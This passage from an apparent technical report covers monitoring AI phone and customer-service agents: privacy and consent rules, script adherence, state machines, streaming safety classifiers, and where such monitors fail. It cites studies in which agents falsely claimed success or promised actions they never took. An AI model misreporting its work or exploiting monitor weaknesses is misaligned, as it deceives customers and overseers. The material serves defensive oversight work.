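To check whether the rules match the law, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the text of the GDPR articles and asked it to judge 251 of the violations independently. It agreed with the scorer on 88 per cent of them overall, but on only 71 per cent of the consent violations, where it is less clear when a company needs permission.

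### When the labels are wrong

The perfect score also assumes that the software labels every piece of personal data correctly. To measure the effect of labelling errors, Kahani and colleagues randomly removed labels in one test and added wrong ones in another. The table gives the worst result among the agents and, for misses, among the rules as well.

| Share of labels removed or added | Highest miss rate, per dialogue with a violation | Highest false-alarm rate, per clean dialogue |
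|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

The 12 and 16 per cent figures come from different tests, so they do not show one monitor making both kinds of error at once. Added labels caused no false alarms for the bank-onboarding agent, probably because its purpose allows most kinds of data. The purpose rule missed nothing at any level, but only because the researchers left the purpose labels intact.

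Speech recognition could produce both kinds of error, since a garbled surname may lose its label and an ordinary phrase misheard as a name may gain one. Ten per cent also looks optimistic for recognised speech, given how much of the personal data in it recognisers miss. Real errors also cluster, because software that mishears a surname once will probably mishear it throughout the call, whereas random errors give the monitor a fresh chance at each event. In a cascade, these errors mainly affect the caller's words.

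The tests did not cover errors in the session state, which could do more damage. A missing label affects one event, but if the software wrongly records that a caller has passed verification, every later disclosure on the call will look legitimate. C-Trace keeps its consent events reliable by accepting them only from the application, for example when a user opts in explicitly. On the phone, the customer may give consent by speaking, and the record then depends on the speech recogniser. An operator can reduce the risk by asking for a keypad press before recording a consent or a password.

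C-Trace checks the four rules in about two millionths of a second per event. Almost all the delay in a live monitor of this type would come from labelling the speech.

### Facts that are not in the call

Even with correct labels and a correct session state, a monitor can decide wrongly because it lacks a fact. For example, a patient may have told her clinic last year not to discuss her results with her husband, and nothing in today's call would reveal that.

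Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, studied this problem with office assistants that send emails and share files. In one case, a user asks the assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in the folder contains pay guidance that only HR staff and managers may see, but neither its name nor the tool's output indicates this.

The Sentinel monitor keeps a graph of people, documents and projects, including attributes the agent cannot see, such as who may read each file. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel applies it to a temporary copy of the graph and checks the result against seven rules. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification.

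Wu and Gong ran five models on 120 cases and had people review every run. Sentinel gave a decision on 599 runs, of which the reviewers had labelled 304 as violations and 295 as clean. It missed 37 violations (about 12 per cent) and raised 5 false alarms (under 2 per cent of clean runs). In ten of the misses, Sentinel had asked for clarification, which Wu and Gong count as a miss because the software had not stopped the action by itself. A simple filter that looked only at visible content also raised 5 false alarms, but it missed 182 violations.

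Telling the agents the company's general rules helped less, because an agent cannot apply a rule about HR-only files without knowing which files are HR-only. Violations fell from 286 to 122 in 300 runs of the risky cases, and the effect varied greatly between models.

Sentinel had every relevant fact in these tests. In a separate experiment, Wu and Gong deleted people and documents from the graph at random. Sentinel caught all violations with the complete graph, an average of 87 per cent with 90 per cent of the graph left, and 52 per cent with half left. It apparently caught them all with the complete graph because the experiment used the designed cases and not the reviewed runs, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 37 misses. Still, the decline suggests that a bank or clinic would gain more from connecting its monitor to up-to-date records of authority and restrictions than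 from writing cleverer rules.

Sentinel could not monitor Helen Marsh's call, because it checks only tool calls, not what the agent says. Its method would also need changing. When an assistant sends an email, Sentinel treats the message as if it may contain anything the assistant has read in that session. Applied to speech, this rule would flag every sentence after the account lookup, including "I'm sorry, I can't verify you." A phone monitor has to identify which facts each sentence conveys.

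### Disclosures that contain no personal data

Deciding whether a disclosure was allowed is hardest when the agent gives data away without stating it. At event 5 in the lost-card call, the agent said that the name matched and the address did not. Meyer and colleagues call such a reply an oracle, a security term for a system that answers questions about a secret without revealing it.

An agent that says which detail failed verification can save an attacker a great deal of work. Suppose a thief has a stolen card, ten possible names for its owner and twenty possible addresses. The thief may have to try all 200 combinations if the agent says only that verification failed, but needs at most 20 attempts if it says which detail was wrong, because each attempt tests the name and the address separately.

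Until verification succeeds, the monitor can catch obvious disclosures by flagging any reply that mentions a verification detail together with a word such as "match", "correct" or "different". This rule would catch event 5 but miss "Have you moved recently?", which points to the address just as clearly. It would also miss an agent that asks the caller to repeat only her address, which implies that the name was correct. Flagging every mention of an address would catch both, but it would also stop the agent from explaining that it needs a name and either an address or a phone number.

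A stricter rule is that after a caller fails verification, the agent may give only approved replies, such as a fixed refusal and the published phone number. This prevents nearly all of these leaks, but the agent sounds unhelpful to genuine customers whose details it misheard.

For agents that need more freedom, an LLM judge or a small trained classifier could check a more general rule, that the agent's reply after a failed verification should not depend on which detail was wrong. The judge would receive the conversation, but not the customer record or the comparison result, and try to identify the wrong detail. If the judge can identify it from the conversation, the caller can too. A judge that also received the record might read a hint into a neutral sentence because it already had the answer.

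C-Trace, Sentinel and AudAgent were not tested on this kind of disclosure, so they provide no expected error rate for such a judge. An operator could measure one with fairly little effort by simulating the same call several times, with a different detail wrong each time, and checking whether the judge can tell the agent's replies apart.

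## Detecting departures from the script

Companies checked whether human phone agents kept to a script long before they used AI agents. *A combined approach to the analysis of speech conversations* (2022) describes the usual method, in which staff who place outbound calls have a set script to complete and supervisors listen to a random selection of calls. A small selection will usually miss rare faults. If a supervisor hears 2 per cent of a week's calls and ten of that week's calls contain a fault, the chance of hearing none of the ten is about 82 per cent (0.98¹⁰).

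Script-adherence software transcribes every call and searches the text. NICE's *Monitor Agent Phrases*, a help page for one such product, shows managers how to check whether staff use a new sales script or include legally required language. Some products work during the call. In an example from CX Today's *Real-Time Analytics Can Help Flag and Address Script Non-Compliance*, an agent must mention call recording within the first 45 seconds, and the software alerts a supervisor if the agent does not.

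Some of these tools compare meaning as well as exact words. *AdaCoach* (2022) presents a system for training customer-service staff. It measures how similar each reply is to the standard lines and counts a score above 0.5 as a match. Separate rules check whether a reply breaks the company's service principles. The trainee's overall score is 35 per cent fluency, 35 per cent similarity and 30 per cent compliance, so a trainee can break a rule and still score 70. A combined score may be fine for coaching, but a monitor has to report each violation separately.

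Galimzianov and Vyshegorodtsev (2024), in *Text-Based Detection of On-Hold Scripts in Contact Center Calls*, measured how accurately software can find scripted phrases. They used 1,245 calls from a Russian telecom company, transcribed by speech recognition. Annotators labelled each of 37,297 phrases as putting the customer on hold, returning to the customer, or neither, and a language model was trained to assign the same labels. Its F1 score, averaged over the three labels, was 0.90. The "neither" label covers 98 per cent of the phrases and probably scored close to 1, which would leave an average of about 0.85 for the two kinds of hold phrase. The test set contained only about 70 hold phrases, so the estimate is rough.

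### Required statements

To check a required statement, a monitor has to recognise it and determine when it is due. The simplest detector searches for a phrase. At Riley's bank, it would convert number words to digits and search for "14 business days", so it would miss "fourteen working days". Matching by meaning avoids this problem. A small model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to sentences with similar meanings, and the software compares the list for the agent's sentence with the list for the required one.

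Similarity is a poor test of facts, though. "Your card will arrive within 4 business days" is very close to the required sentence but gives the wrong number. A sensible detector would therefore match by meaning to find the sentence about delivery, then check the number exactly. Hamming's *Regulatory Script Adherence for AI Voice Agents*, a vendor's guide, recommends a similar combination of exact checks for mandatory text, meaning checks for the intent of a policy, and timing checks for when the agent said the line.

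The timing check determines when the monitor can report a violation. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) use three verdicts in *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties*. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the events so far would satisfy the rule, "violated" if no continuation would, and "unknown" otherwise. In their example, event *b* must follow event *a* within 30 time units. If *a* happens at time 20 and *b* has not followed, the verdict stays "unknown" until time 50 and is "violated" after that. Without the time limit, the verdict would stay "unknown" forever, because *b* could always come later.

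The end of the call is the latest deadline for any required statement, but a monitor that checks only then will detect an omission too late for the agent to make the statement. Operators should set an earlier deadline where they can, either a time, such as 45 seconds into the call, or an event, such as the agent's first question about the account. An event is often better, because a caller who spends a minute explaining the problem can make the agent miss a fixed time.

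The monitor also has to allow for the delay in receiving transcripts. If the agent gives the recording notice at 44 seconds and the transcript arrives at 46, a monitor that decides at 45 will raise a false alarm. It should wait until it has the transcript of everything said before the deadline. Grosen and colleagues adapt their method to events whose times are known only approximately, as is usual with transcripts.

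The law fixes some required statements, and their deadlines differ. In the United States, the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act requires companies that collect debts owed to others to disclose, in their first conversation with the debtor, that they are attempting to collect a debt and will use any information they obtain for that purpose. In later conversations, they must disclose that they are debt collectors. The Act also forbids them to discuss the debt with most other people, and an agent that gives the notice before it knows who has answered may reveal the debt to a relative or flatmate. The monitor should therefore start looking for the notice once the agent has established that it is speaking to the debtor. A rule such as "within 30 seconds of the call connecting" would encourage the agent to give the notice too early.

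Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets an earlier deadline. Providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people are told, by the time of the first interaction, that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies this duty from 2 August 2026. The notice contains no personal data, so the agent can give it in its first sentence, before any identity check.

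Neither law requires a fixed sentence. An operator may still want one, because proving that the agent said a specific sentence is easier than proving that it conveyed the right meaning.

### Forbidden statements

A forbidden statement reverses the timing. The table shows the verdict on one statement under each kind of rule.

| Rule | The agent says it | The deadline passes, or the call ends, without it |
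|---|---|---|
| Required | Satisfied | Violated |
| Forbidden | Violated | Satisfied |

The monitor can detect a forbidden statement as soon as the agent produces the words, and nothing said later undoes it. The monitor can confirm an omission only at the deadline, but an omission is easier to prevent because the software can remind the agent at any time before then.

The right detector for a forbidden statement depends on how many ways there are to say it. Campbell's hotel receptionist must not reveal its internal instructions, and software can check each reply for long runs of words from those instructions. This check would miss a summary that used different words. Prices are also simple to check, because the monitor can compare any amount in the reply with what the pricing tool returned. In the freight tests described earlier, this comparison would have caught the offer of 24,000 pesos.

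Broader prohibitions, such as "give no investment advice", need a classifier, because no list of phrases could cover them. The developer collects examples of allowed and forbidden replies and trains a small model to distinguish them. The allowed examples should include replies that closely resemble forbidden ones. "I can't tell you whether to buy shares" and "I'd buy shares now" use many of the same words, and a classifier trained only on obvious cases may flag both.

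Telling the agent what to avoid is not enough, so an operator also needs a separate check on what it says. *COMPASS* (2026) tested seven language models on 5,920 text requests in eight industries, using each organisation's lists of what the model may and may not do. The models handled over 95 per cent of legitimate requests correctly, but refused only 13 to 40 per cent of adversarial requests for something forbidden. These results are for the models themselves and do not measure how accurate a separate check would be.

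### The order of steps

To check order, the monitor needs a state machine, which lists the stages a call can be in and the events that move it from one stage to the next. The one below covers the lost-card procedure at Riley's bank.

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| No loss reported | The caller reports a lost or stolen card | Card status unknown |
| Card status unknown | The lookup shows that the card is active | Freeze offer due |
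| Card status unknown | The lookup shows that the card is already frozen | Replacement allowed |
| Freeze offer due | The agent offers a freeze | Replacement allowed |
| Replacement allowed | The replacement order goes through | Delivery estimate due |
| Delivery estimate due | The agent says "14 business days" | Complete |

A call violates the script if the agent orders a replacement before the call reaches "Replacement allowed", or if the call ends in "Delivery estimate due". A full version would need another state for callers who accept the offer of a freeze, since the freeze should then succeed before the agent replaces the card.

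Verification needs its own state machine that runs in parallel with this one. If a single machine required verification first and the freeze offer second, the Helen Marsh call would never get past the first stage, and the monitor would not detect the missing offer. The next table shows the result of running both machines on that call.

| Event | Lost-card state afterwards | Verification | Verdict on the freeze rule |
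|---|---|---|---|
| The caller reports the loss and gives her details | Card status unknown | Not verified | Unknown |
| The lookup returns an active card and 48 Corbett Street | Freeze offer due | Not verified | Unknown |
| The comparison finds the wrong address | Freeze offer due | Failed | Unknown |
| The agent reads out the address on file | Freeze offer due | Failed | Unknown |
| The caller asks for a new card | Freeze offer due | Failed | Unknown |
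| The agent proposes the replacement order | Freeze offer due | Failed | Violated |
| The order goes through | Delivery estimate due | Failed | Violated |
| The agent says "14 business days" | Complete | Failed | Violated |

The agent breaks the offer rule when it proposes the replacement order without first offering to freeze the old card. Until then, it could still have made the offer and complied. The proposed order also breaks the verification rule, so the monitor should report two faults. A monitor that reads tool calls can detect both before the software runs the order, while one that reads only speech gets its first evidence when the agent mentions delivery. If nobody stops the order, the state machine must still advance so that it can check the delivery estimate next.

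Each card needs its own state. If Helen Marsh had lost two cards, an offer to freeze one would not permit the agent to replace the other.

Most of the difficulty lies in identifying the actions in the agent's speech. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) describes a way of labelling them. In its example, "Blue is available; would you like me to make that change?", the agent presents an option and then asks for permission, which count as two actions. The earlier tool result helps show what the reply means but isn't an action itself. On a lost-card call, "I've ordered your new card, and shall I freeze the old one?" contains a report and an offer, and the offer comes too late, after the agent has ordered the new card. Software that gave the whole reply a single label could miss this. A small classifier can probably recognise ordinary freeze offers, but doubtful ones such as "you can also freeze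 cards in our app" may need an LLM judge.

Developers can also write the same requirement as a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example G(¬*auth* ⇒ ¬*access*), which means that at every point, if the agent is not authenticated, it does not access data. The freeze rule has to look backwards:

G(*replace* ⇒ O *offer*)

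Here, G means "at every point" and O means "at this point or an earlier one", so if the agent replaces an active lost card, it must already have offered to freeze it. C-Trace's consent rule has the same form. *SoK* (2026) describes another such monitor, TemporalGuard, which converts each message into true-or-false statements and checks them against rules about what has happened so far.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) suggests a way to test the rules. The researchers ran 18 recorded simulations of medical evacuations through their own monitor and through MonPoly, an independent rule-checking program, and both found violations at the same six points. A bank could test its state machine the same way, but both programs would give the same wrong answer if they received the same wrong labels.

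Software can also enforce the order instead of only checking it. Campbell's guide describes a LiveKit feature that runs a fixed sequence of tasks, each with only the tools it needs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which restricts what the language model can generate so that its actions follow the developer's order rules. Its developers report full compliance on several benchmarks. As with C-Trace, this result largely follows from the design, and it does not show whether software can recognise a spoken freeze offer.

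### Scoring a whole procedure

Many tests check only whether the agent reached the right result, so they can miss departures from its instructions along the way. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the conversation record against them. In one airline conversation, a standard benchmark gave the agent full marks because the final database was correct. AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100, partly because the agent had not checked that its changes had taken effect.

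*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduces JourneyBench, a benchmark that scores how well an agent follows a procedure. It uses three customer-service procedures, for online shopping, loan applications and telecoms. Each is a graph of tasks, with conditions that determine which task comes next. A path through the graph gives the exact sequence of tool calls the agent should make. The researchers simulated 703 text conversations, with GPT-4o as the customer. In some, a tool failed or the customer left out a required detail, and the correct sequence stopped at the point where the agent could no longer continue.

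The benchmark's User Journey Coverage Score works as follows for one conversation:

- If any tool call is missing, extra or out of order, the score is 0.
- Otherwise, the score is the number of correct parameters divided by the number expected.

The overall score is the average over all conversations. Suppose the correct sequence for a lost card is a lookup, a freeze and a replacement, with four parameters in total. An agent that makes all three calls but gets one parameter, the delivery address, wrong scores 0.75. An agent that skips the freeze scores 0, and so does one that harmlessly looks up the card twice.

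Balaji and colleagues compared giving an agent the whole procedure in a single prompt with using a state machine. The state machine shows the model only the current task and its tools, and the tool's result determines the next task. The table gives the scores for GPT-4o.

| Type of conversation | Single prompt | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
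| The customer leaves out a required detail | 0.309 | 0.530 |

The state machine made no difference when everything worked. It helped when something went wrong, because agents with a single prompt often carried on despite a missing detail or failed result. Averaged over the three industries, GPT-4o scored 0.564 with the single prompt and 0.717 with the state machine. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.649 with the state machine, higher than GPT-4o without it.

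All four models in the test date from 2024, and newer ones may gain less from the state machine. Some low scores also occurred because the simulated customer ended the conversation early or invented details. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which uses the state-machine design on more than 6,000 calls a day, but they report no adherence score for those calls.

The score's main weakness for a voice monitor is that it covers only tool calls. If a customer declines a freeze, the correct sequence is a lookup and a replacement. An agent that never offered the freeze would make the same two calls and get full marks.

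### Permitted topics

A topic classifier takes a description of the agent's job and a piece of the conversation, and estimates the probability that the two are unrelated. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built two of these classifiers without real customer data, which a company doesn't have before launch. They used GPT-4o to write job descriptions with matching and unrelated user requests, then trained small models on these pairs.

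On 17,201 held-out synthetic pairs, the better classifier had precision and recall of 0.99. It took about 0.03 seconds per pair on a modest graphics processor, which is fast enough for a live call. A simpler method that required no training and measured the similarity between the job description and the request had a recall of only 0.42.

Real calls will probably be harder to classify than the test pairs, which came from the same process as the training pairs, although Chua and colleagues report consistent results on pairs written by other language models. On harmful requests from HarmBench, a separate benchmark, the classifier that had done best on synthetic pairs caught 83 per cent, while the other caught 99 per cent. A good score on synthetic data is therefore weak evidence for which classifier an operator should choose.

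These classifiers also assess the user's request, but whether the agent has departed from its script depends on its reply. If a caller asks the hotel receptionist for a poem and it declines, only the caller has gone off topic. A monitor should therefore classify the agent's reply together with the caller's request, and the developer would need to train and test it on such pairs. To avoid flagging a friendly remark about the weather, the monitor could wait for two off-topic replies in a row, but it would then miss a single short poem.

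An LLM judge can handle topics that are hard to define in advance. Campbell describes one that looks for off-topic answers, and calls its result "a signal, not a verdict". Because a judge is slow, LiveKit's design for live calls runs it in parallel with the conversation. The judge reads the accumulated transcript, and any correction takes effect on the agent's next turn. This adds no delay, but the caller will already have heard the reply that prompted the correction.

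Judges also disagree with each other, more on some questions than on others. In *Inquesto Score*, Baali and Raj (2026) had two language models judge the same simulated billing calls. The models agreed 91 per cent of the time on whether the agent had given wrong information, but only 68 per cent of the time on whether it had reverted to a detail the caller had corrected. Both judges could be wrong even when they agreed, and at least one was wrong in the 32 per cent of decisions where they disagreed on the second question.

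### Comparing words with actions

An agent also departs from its script when it claims to have done something it has not. To detect this, the monitor has to check each claim in the agent's speech against the tool record. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) includes a checklist for this kind of audit: find the tool call that would support the claim, check that it returned relevant data, and check that the data supports the claim.

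Xu and colleagues distinguish between producing a tool call, sending it and establishing what happened afterwards. If the agent says "I've frozen your card", the verdict depends on how far the freeze has got, as the table shows.

| Tool record when the agent speaks | Verdict on "I've frozen your card" |
|---|---|
| No freeze call | Unsupported |
| A freeze call that the software has not yet run, or that has not returned a result | Premature |
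| A freeze call that returned an error | Contradicted |
| A successful freeze of a different card | Contradicted, unless the caller asked about that card |
| A successful freeze of this card | Supported |

Ordinary code can do most of this once the software has identified the action and the card. The monitor should also account for tense. "I'll freeze your card" is a promise, so the monitor should treat it like a required statement and wait to see whether the freeze follows. Baali and Raj record a "promised, not done" failure when their judge rates the call as successful but the required tool call never happened.

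Asking an LLM judge whether the whole task succeeded is much less reliable. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated text conversations in which agents handled airline, retail and telecoms requests. In 616 of them, the agent's last message claimed success although the final database was wrong. Advani tested how well five judge models, with several prompts, distinguished these false claims from genuine successes. The best judge reached an AUROC of 0.64, meaning it gave a randomly chosen false claim a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges tended to accept confident closing messages, and giving them the full task specification did not help.

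A simple classifier that weighs words and word pairs reached 0.83 on tasks not in its training data. The table compares it with the best judge when each flags the most suspicious 10 per cent of conversations.

| | Word classifier | Best LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 72% | 13% |
| Flagged conversations that were false claims | 50% | 58% |
| Time per check | About 1 ms | About 4,000 ms |

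A judge that takes four seconds could not check each reply before the caller hears it, because the agents in the freight tests typically answered faster than that. But the classifier did worse on subjects it was not trained on. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the other way round, its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, depending on the type of model. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new subject, it recovered to about 0.8.

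Advani's labels may also make the judges look somewhat worse than they are. A conversation counted as a false claim if the final message matched certain phrases and the database was wrong. This rule could include conversations in which the agent booked the wrong flight and truthfully reported the booking. Human reviewers agreed with 92 per cent of the labels in a sample.

Some evidence favours the judges. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that its LLM judge could generally identify when the tool calls contradicted an agent's claim of success, though it gives no error rate. This may be partly because checking whether an email has the attachment the agent mentioned is easier than working out whether every part of a booking is correct. A monitor should therefore check one claim at a time and use code for the comparison where possible.

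Even a successful tool result is not complete proof, because a tool can fail silently or return old data. For an important action, such as freezing a stolen card, the software can look up the card's status again. Galimzianov and Vyshegorodtsev suggest a similar comparison for human agents. If an agent says "please hold" but the phone system records no hold, either the agent did not place the customer on hold or the system failed to log it.

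### Harmless rephrasing

Language models vary their wording, so a monitor that compares every reply with a fixed text will flag many acceptable replies. Making the agent recite the script would reduce these false alarms, but it would also remove much of the reason for using a language model.

Each rule works better if it checks what matters, whether that is the meaning, the order or a fact. Insight7's *How to Evaluate Sales Call Recordings for Script Adherence* recommends a similar division for human sales staff, with word-for-word checks for regulated statements and checks of intent for ordinary conversation. The table applies this approach to the lost-card call.

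| What the operator needs | Harmless variation | Real departure |
|---|---|---|
| The correct delivery estimate | "Please allow fourteen working days" | "It normally takes about a week" |
| A freeze offer before replacement | "Shall I block the old card first?" | The same question after the order |
| No hint about which detail was wrong | "I wasn't able to verify you" | "Could you check the address?" |

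Rules about order can also be too strict. JourneyBench gives a score of 0 for a repeated lookup, which is reasonable in a benchmark with one correct sequence, but a live monitor that did the same would flag an agent for checking its work. The freeze rule avoids this because it requires only that the offer come before the replacement.

Meaning-based rules also cause errors. An agent might naturally soften the American debt-collection notice to "I'm calling about your account", and a loose similarity threshold might accept this even though it mentions neither the debt nor how any information obtained will be used. For legal notices, the monitor should check each required element separately. If the operator needs the exact words, playing a recording is safer than having the agent generate them.

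## Judging a sentence before it is finished

Checking the agent's whole reply before the caller hears any of it adds a noticeable delay. A streaming classifier avoids most of that delay by classifying the reply while the language model is still producing it, but this means it has to classify fragments. After "The address we have is", the agent might continue with "48 Corbett Street" or with "not something I can read out".

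*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) identifies two errors that streaming adds to ordinary misses and false alarms. The classifier can stop a reply that would have stayed harmless, or stop a harmful one only after the user has received the harmful part. Making a classifier quicker to stop replies usually reduces the second error but increases the first.

A classifier that does well on complete replies can do badly on fragments. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to recognise harmful replies. It wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of harmless replies when run on complete text, and 37 per cent when run on each reply as it grew. The model had been trained only on complete replies, and repeated checks also give a harmless reply many chances to be wrongly flagged.

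### One verdict per token

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Streaming Content Monitor, built by Li and colleagues, scores each token as it arrives, based on the user's message and the reply so far. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor labels that token harmful.

To train it, the researchers needed a label for every token, which was awkward because a single word is rarely harmful by itself. They collected 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies and had a language model mark each sentence of the replies as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, they labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the remaining words as harmless. This rule is crude because, if "The address we have is 48 Corbett Street" were a harmful sentence, "address" would get the same label as "Corbett".

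During training, a second scorer judged the complete reply, and the system was penalised if the reply was harmful but no single token scored highly. This trained the token scorer to predict harm later in the reply. The second scorer is not used once the monitor is deployed.

The simplest decision rule is to stop the reply at the first flagged token. The Streaming Content Monitor can instead stop it after *k* flagged tokens anywhere in the reply. In tests by Li and colleagues, raising *k* increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. With *k* chosen from 1 to 10 using separate validation data, the largest version caught 97 per cent of harmful replies and flagged about 2 per cent of harmless ones. The test replies came from the same collection as the training replies, so the monitor would probably do worse on other text.

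On average the monitor needed the first 18 per cent of a harmful reply. Harmful replies in this collection average about 415 words, so that is roughly 75 words, more than a phone agent usually says in one turn.

HaloGuard 2.0 also scores every token, but its training labels are different. In each harmful training reply, tokens count as safe before the onset, the point where the harmful text begins, and as unsafe after it. When a reply starts safely and then turns harmful, the tokens near the onset carry three to five times the normal weight in training, so that the classifier learns both whether and when to stop the reply.

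The English version stops a reply if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two in a row score at least 0.70. Lenin and colleagues chose this rule because a rule that needs a long run of high scores can't catch a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Such misses barely affect average benchmark scores, since few test replies are that short. They matter more on phone calls, where a leaked house number or card digit may be the whole answer.

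Across 12,347 replies from six benchmarks, HaloGuard 2.0 missed 19.5 per cent of the harmful replies and flagged 14.3 per cent of the harmless ones. Even when it catches a harmful reply, the words between the start of the harmful content and the verdict have already been sent. Lenin and colleagues therefore advise operators who can't tolerate any leak to hold back a short stretch of output.

### One verdict per sentence

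Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, build that delay into the design. Their software works as follows:

1. The language model writes the first chunk of its reply into a hidden buffer.
2. SentGuard checks this chunk, together with the user's message, while the language model writes the second chunk.
3. If the first chunk passes, the software releases it to the user. If not, the software blocks or revises the reply.
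4. SentGuard checks the first two chunks together, and the process continues to the end of the reply.

The paper calls the chunks sentences, but most are shorter than a sentence. The software cuts the text at every comma, full stop, question mark and exclamation mark, which gives chunks of about ten tokens. It has no special rule for numbers, so it would cut a balance written as "£1,204.50" at both the comma and the decimal point.

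A check takes about 36 milliseconds. For an average reply of 160 tokens in 16 chunks, pausing for every check would add 576 milliseconds. If the model keeps writing during the checks, they add only 36 milliseconds, for the last chunk, provided each chunk takes longer than that to write. Yu and colleagues calculated these figures by replaying finished replies at simulated speeds. The figures exclude the wait for the first chunk, which is about a quarter of a second at 40 tokens a second. In a cascade, much of that wait may add no delay, because the synthesiser often needs a phrase before it can start speaking.

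SentGuard was trained on about 56,000 complete and partial conversations. Each harmful reply has a label marking the first sentence that contains evidence of harm. Versions cut off before that sentence count as safe, and versions cut off shortly after it count as unsafe. This gives the model examples of harmless openings to replies that later turn harmful.

Training on partial replies raised the share of harmful replies that SentGuard caught within two chunks from 61 to 89 per cent on one benchmark, WildGuardTest. SentGuard can label a chunk "uncertain", and the streaming tests counted that label as unsafe. An operator who let uncertain chunks through would get fewer false alarms but later detections.

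### Predicting the rest of the sentence

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid false alarms by adding a second check. A small classifier first scores each token. When it flags one, a second version of the same model predicts a summary of what the reply will say next, reasons about the whole and gives its own verdict. The software blocks the reply only if both checks rate it unsafe.

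To train the second model, the researchers cut replies off at random points. GPT-4o then summarised the missing part and explained whether the reply was safe. Another language model compared each summary with the real ending, and the researchers discarded poor matches. The first classifier learned from token labels produced by a larger streaming classifier, so it may have picked up some of that classifier's mistakes.

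On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests answered by GPT-4o, the original classifier wrongly blocked 28.4 per cent of replies, and FreoStream 7.2 per cent. The improvement depended on the second check, because FreoStream's rate was 28.7 per cent without it. The check raised the success rate of attacks designed to extract harmful answers only slightly, from 12.0 to 12.5 per cent.

The timing is less suitable for a phone call, because the agent keeps generating while the second check runs, and that check may write up to 1,024 tokens of prediction and reasoning. Unless the software holds the audio, the caller could hear the address before the check finishes. In a cascade, the agent's model will probably finish the sentence before the second model has predicted it, so it would usually be simpler to wait for the actual words and check those.

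### Detection without token labels

Labelling tokens is expensive, and an operator who changes a rule may have to relabel them. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *NExT-Guard* that a classifier trained only on complete replies already responds internally to risky words as it processes them. Their method reads those internal signals instead of training a new classifier on token labels.

They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They run a set of safe and unsafe examples through an existing classifier and record the highest value each feature reaches in each example. Every feature then gets a score:

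*s* = (mean on unsafe examples − mean on safe examples) / (standard deviation on unsafe examples + standard deviation on safe examples)

Suppose a feature averages 3 on unsafe examples and 1 on safe ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, which gives it a score of 2. A noisier feature with the same averages but standard deviations of 2 would score 0.5. The method typically keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. During a live reply, it multiplies each feature's current value by its score, adds the results and stops the reply if the total passes a threshold.

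NExT-Guard had an average F1 of 84.3 on three benchmarks of replies, compared with 77.0 for the best rival streaming classifier. Almost all of this lead came from SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and no streaming rival exceeded 63.7. On BeaverTails, it scored lower than several rivals. These results are good evidence that useful detection is possible without token labels, but weaker evidence that NExT-Guard is generally better than its rivals.

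### Measuring whether a verdict came in time

A streaming classifier needs measures of timing as well as accuracy. Yu and colleagues use three:

- Detection within *K* sentences is the share of harmful replies that the classifier flags by the end of sentence *K*.
- Mean first detection is the average number of the sentence in which it first flags a harmful reply, leaving out replies it never flags.
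- The streaming false-alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags at any point.

Averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard detected 90.5 per cent of harmful replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41 per cent of harmless replies during streaming. On average, the first detection came at 1.72 sentences. "Sentences" here are the short chunks, so two of them come to about 20 tokens. The false-alarm rate varied from 4.5 to 15.2 per cent between benchmarks. Even at 4.5 per cent of harmless replies, false alarms would interrupt many ordinary phone calls.

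The first two measures count from the start of the reply rather than the start of the harm, so a classifier can score well by stopping replies too early. This invented example with four harmful replies shows how.

| Reply | Harm begins in sentence | Classifier A flags it in | Classifier B flags it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | Never |

Classifier A catches all four replies and is late only once. Classifier B misses one and flags two others before anything harmful has appeared. Yet B detects 75 per cent of the replies within two sentences, compared with 50 per cent for A, and its mean first detection is 1, compared with 3.75 for A. The streaming false-alarm rate would reveal B's premature flags only if the test set included harmless replies with similar openings.

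This seems to happen with real classifiers. Fang and colleagues had people mark the first harmful token in 300 replies, then compared those marks with where three classifiers stopped each reply. The Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream, another classifier trained on token labels, tended to stop replies before the harmful text began. NExT-Guard stopped them closer to the human marks.

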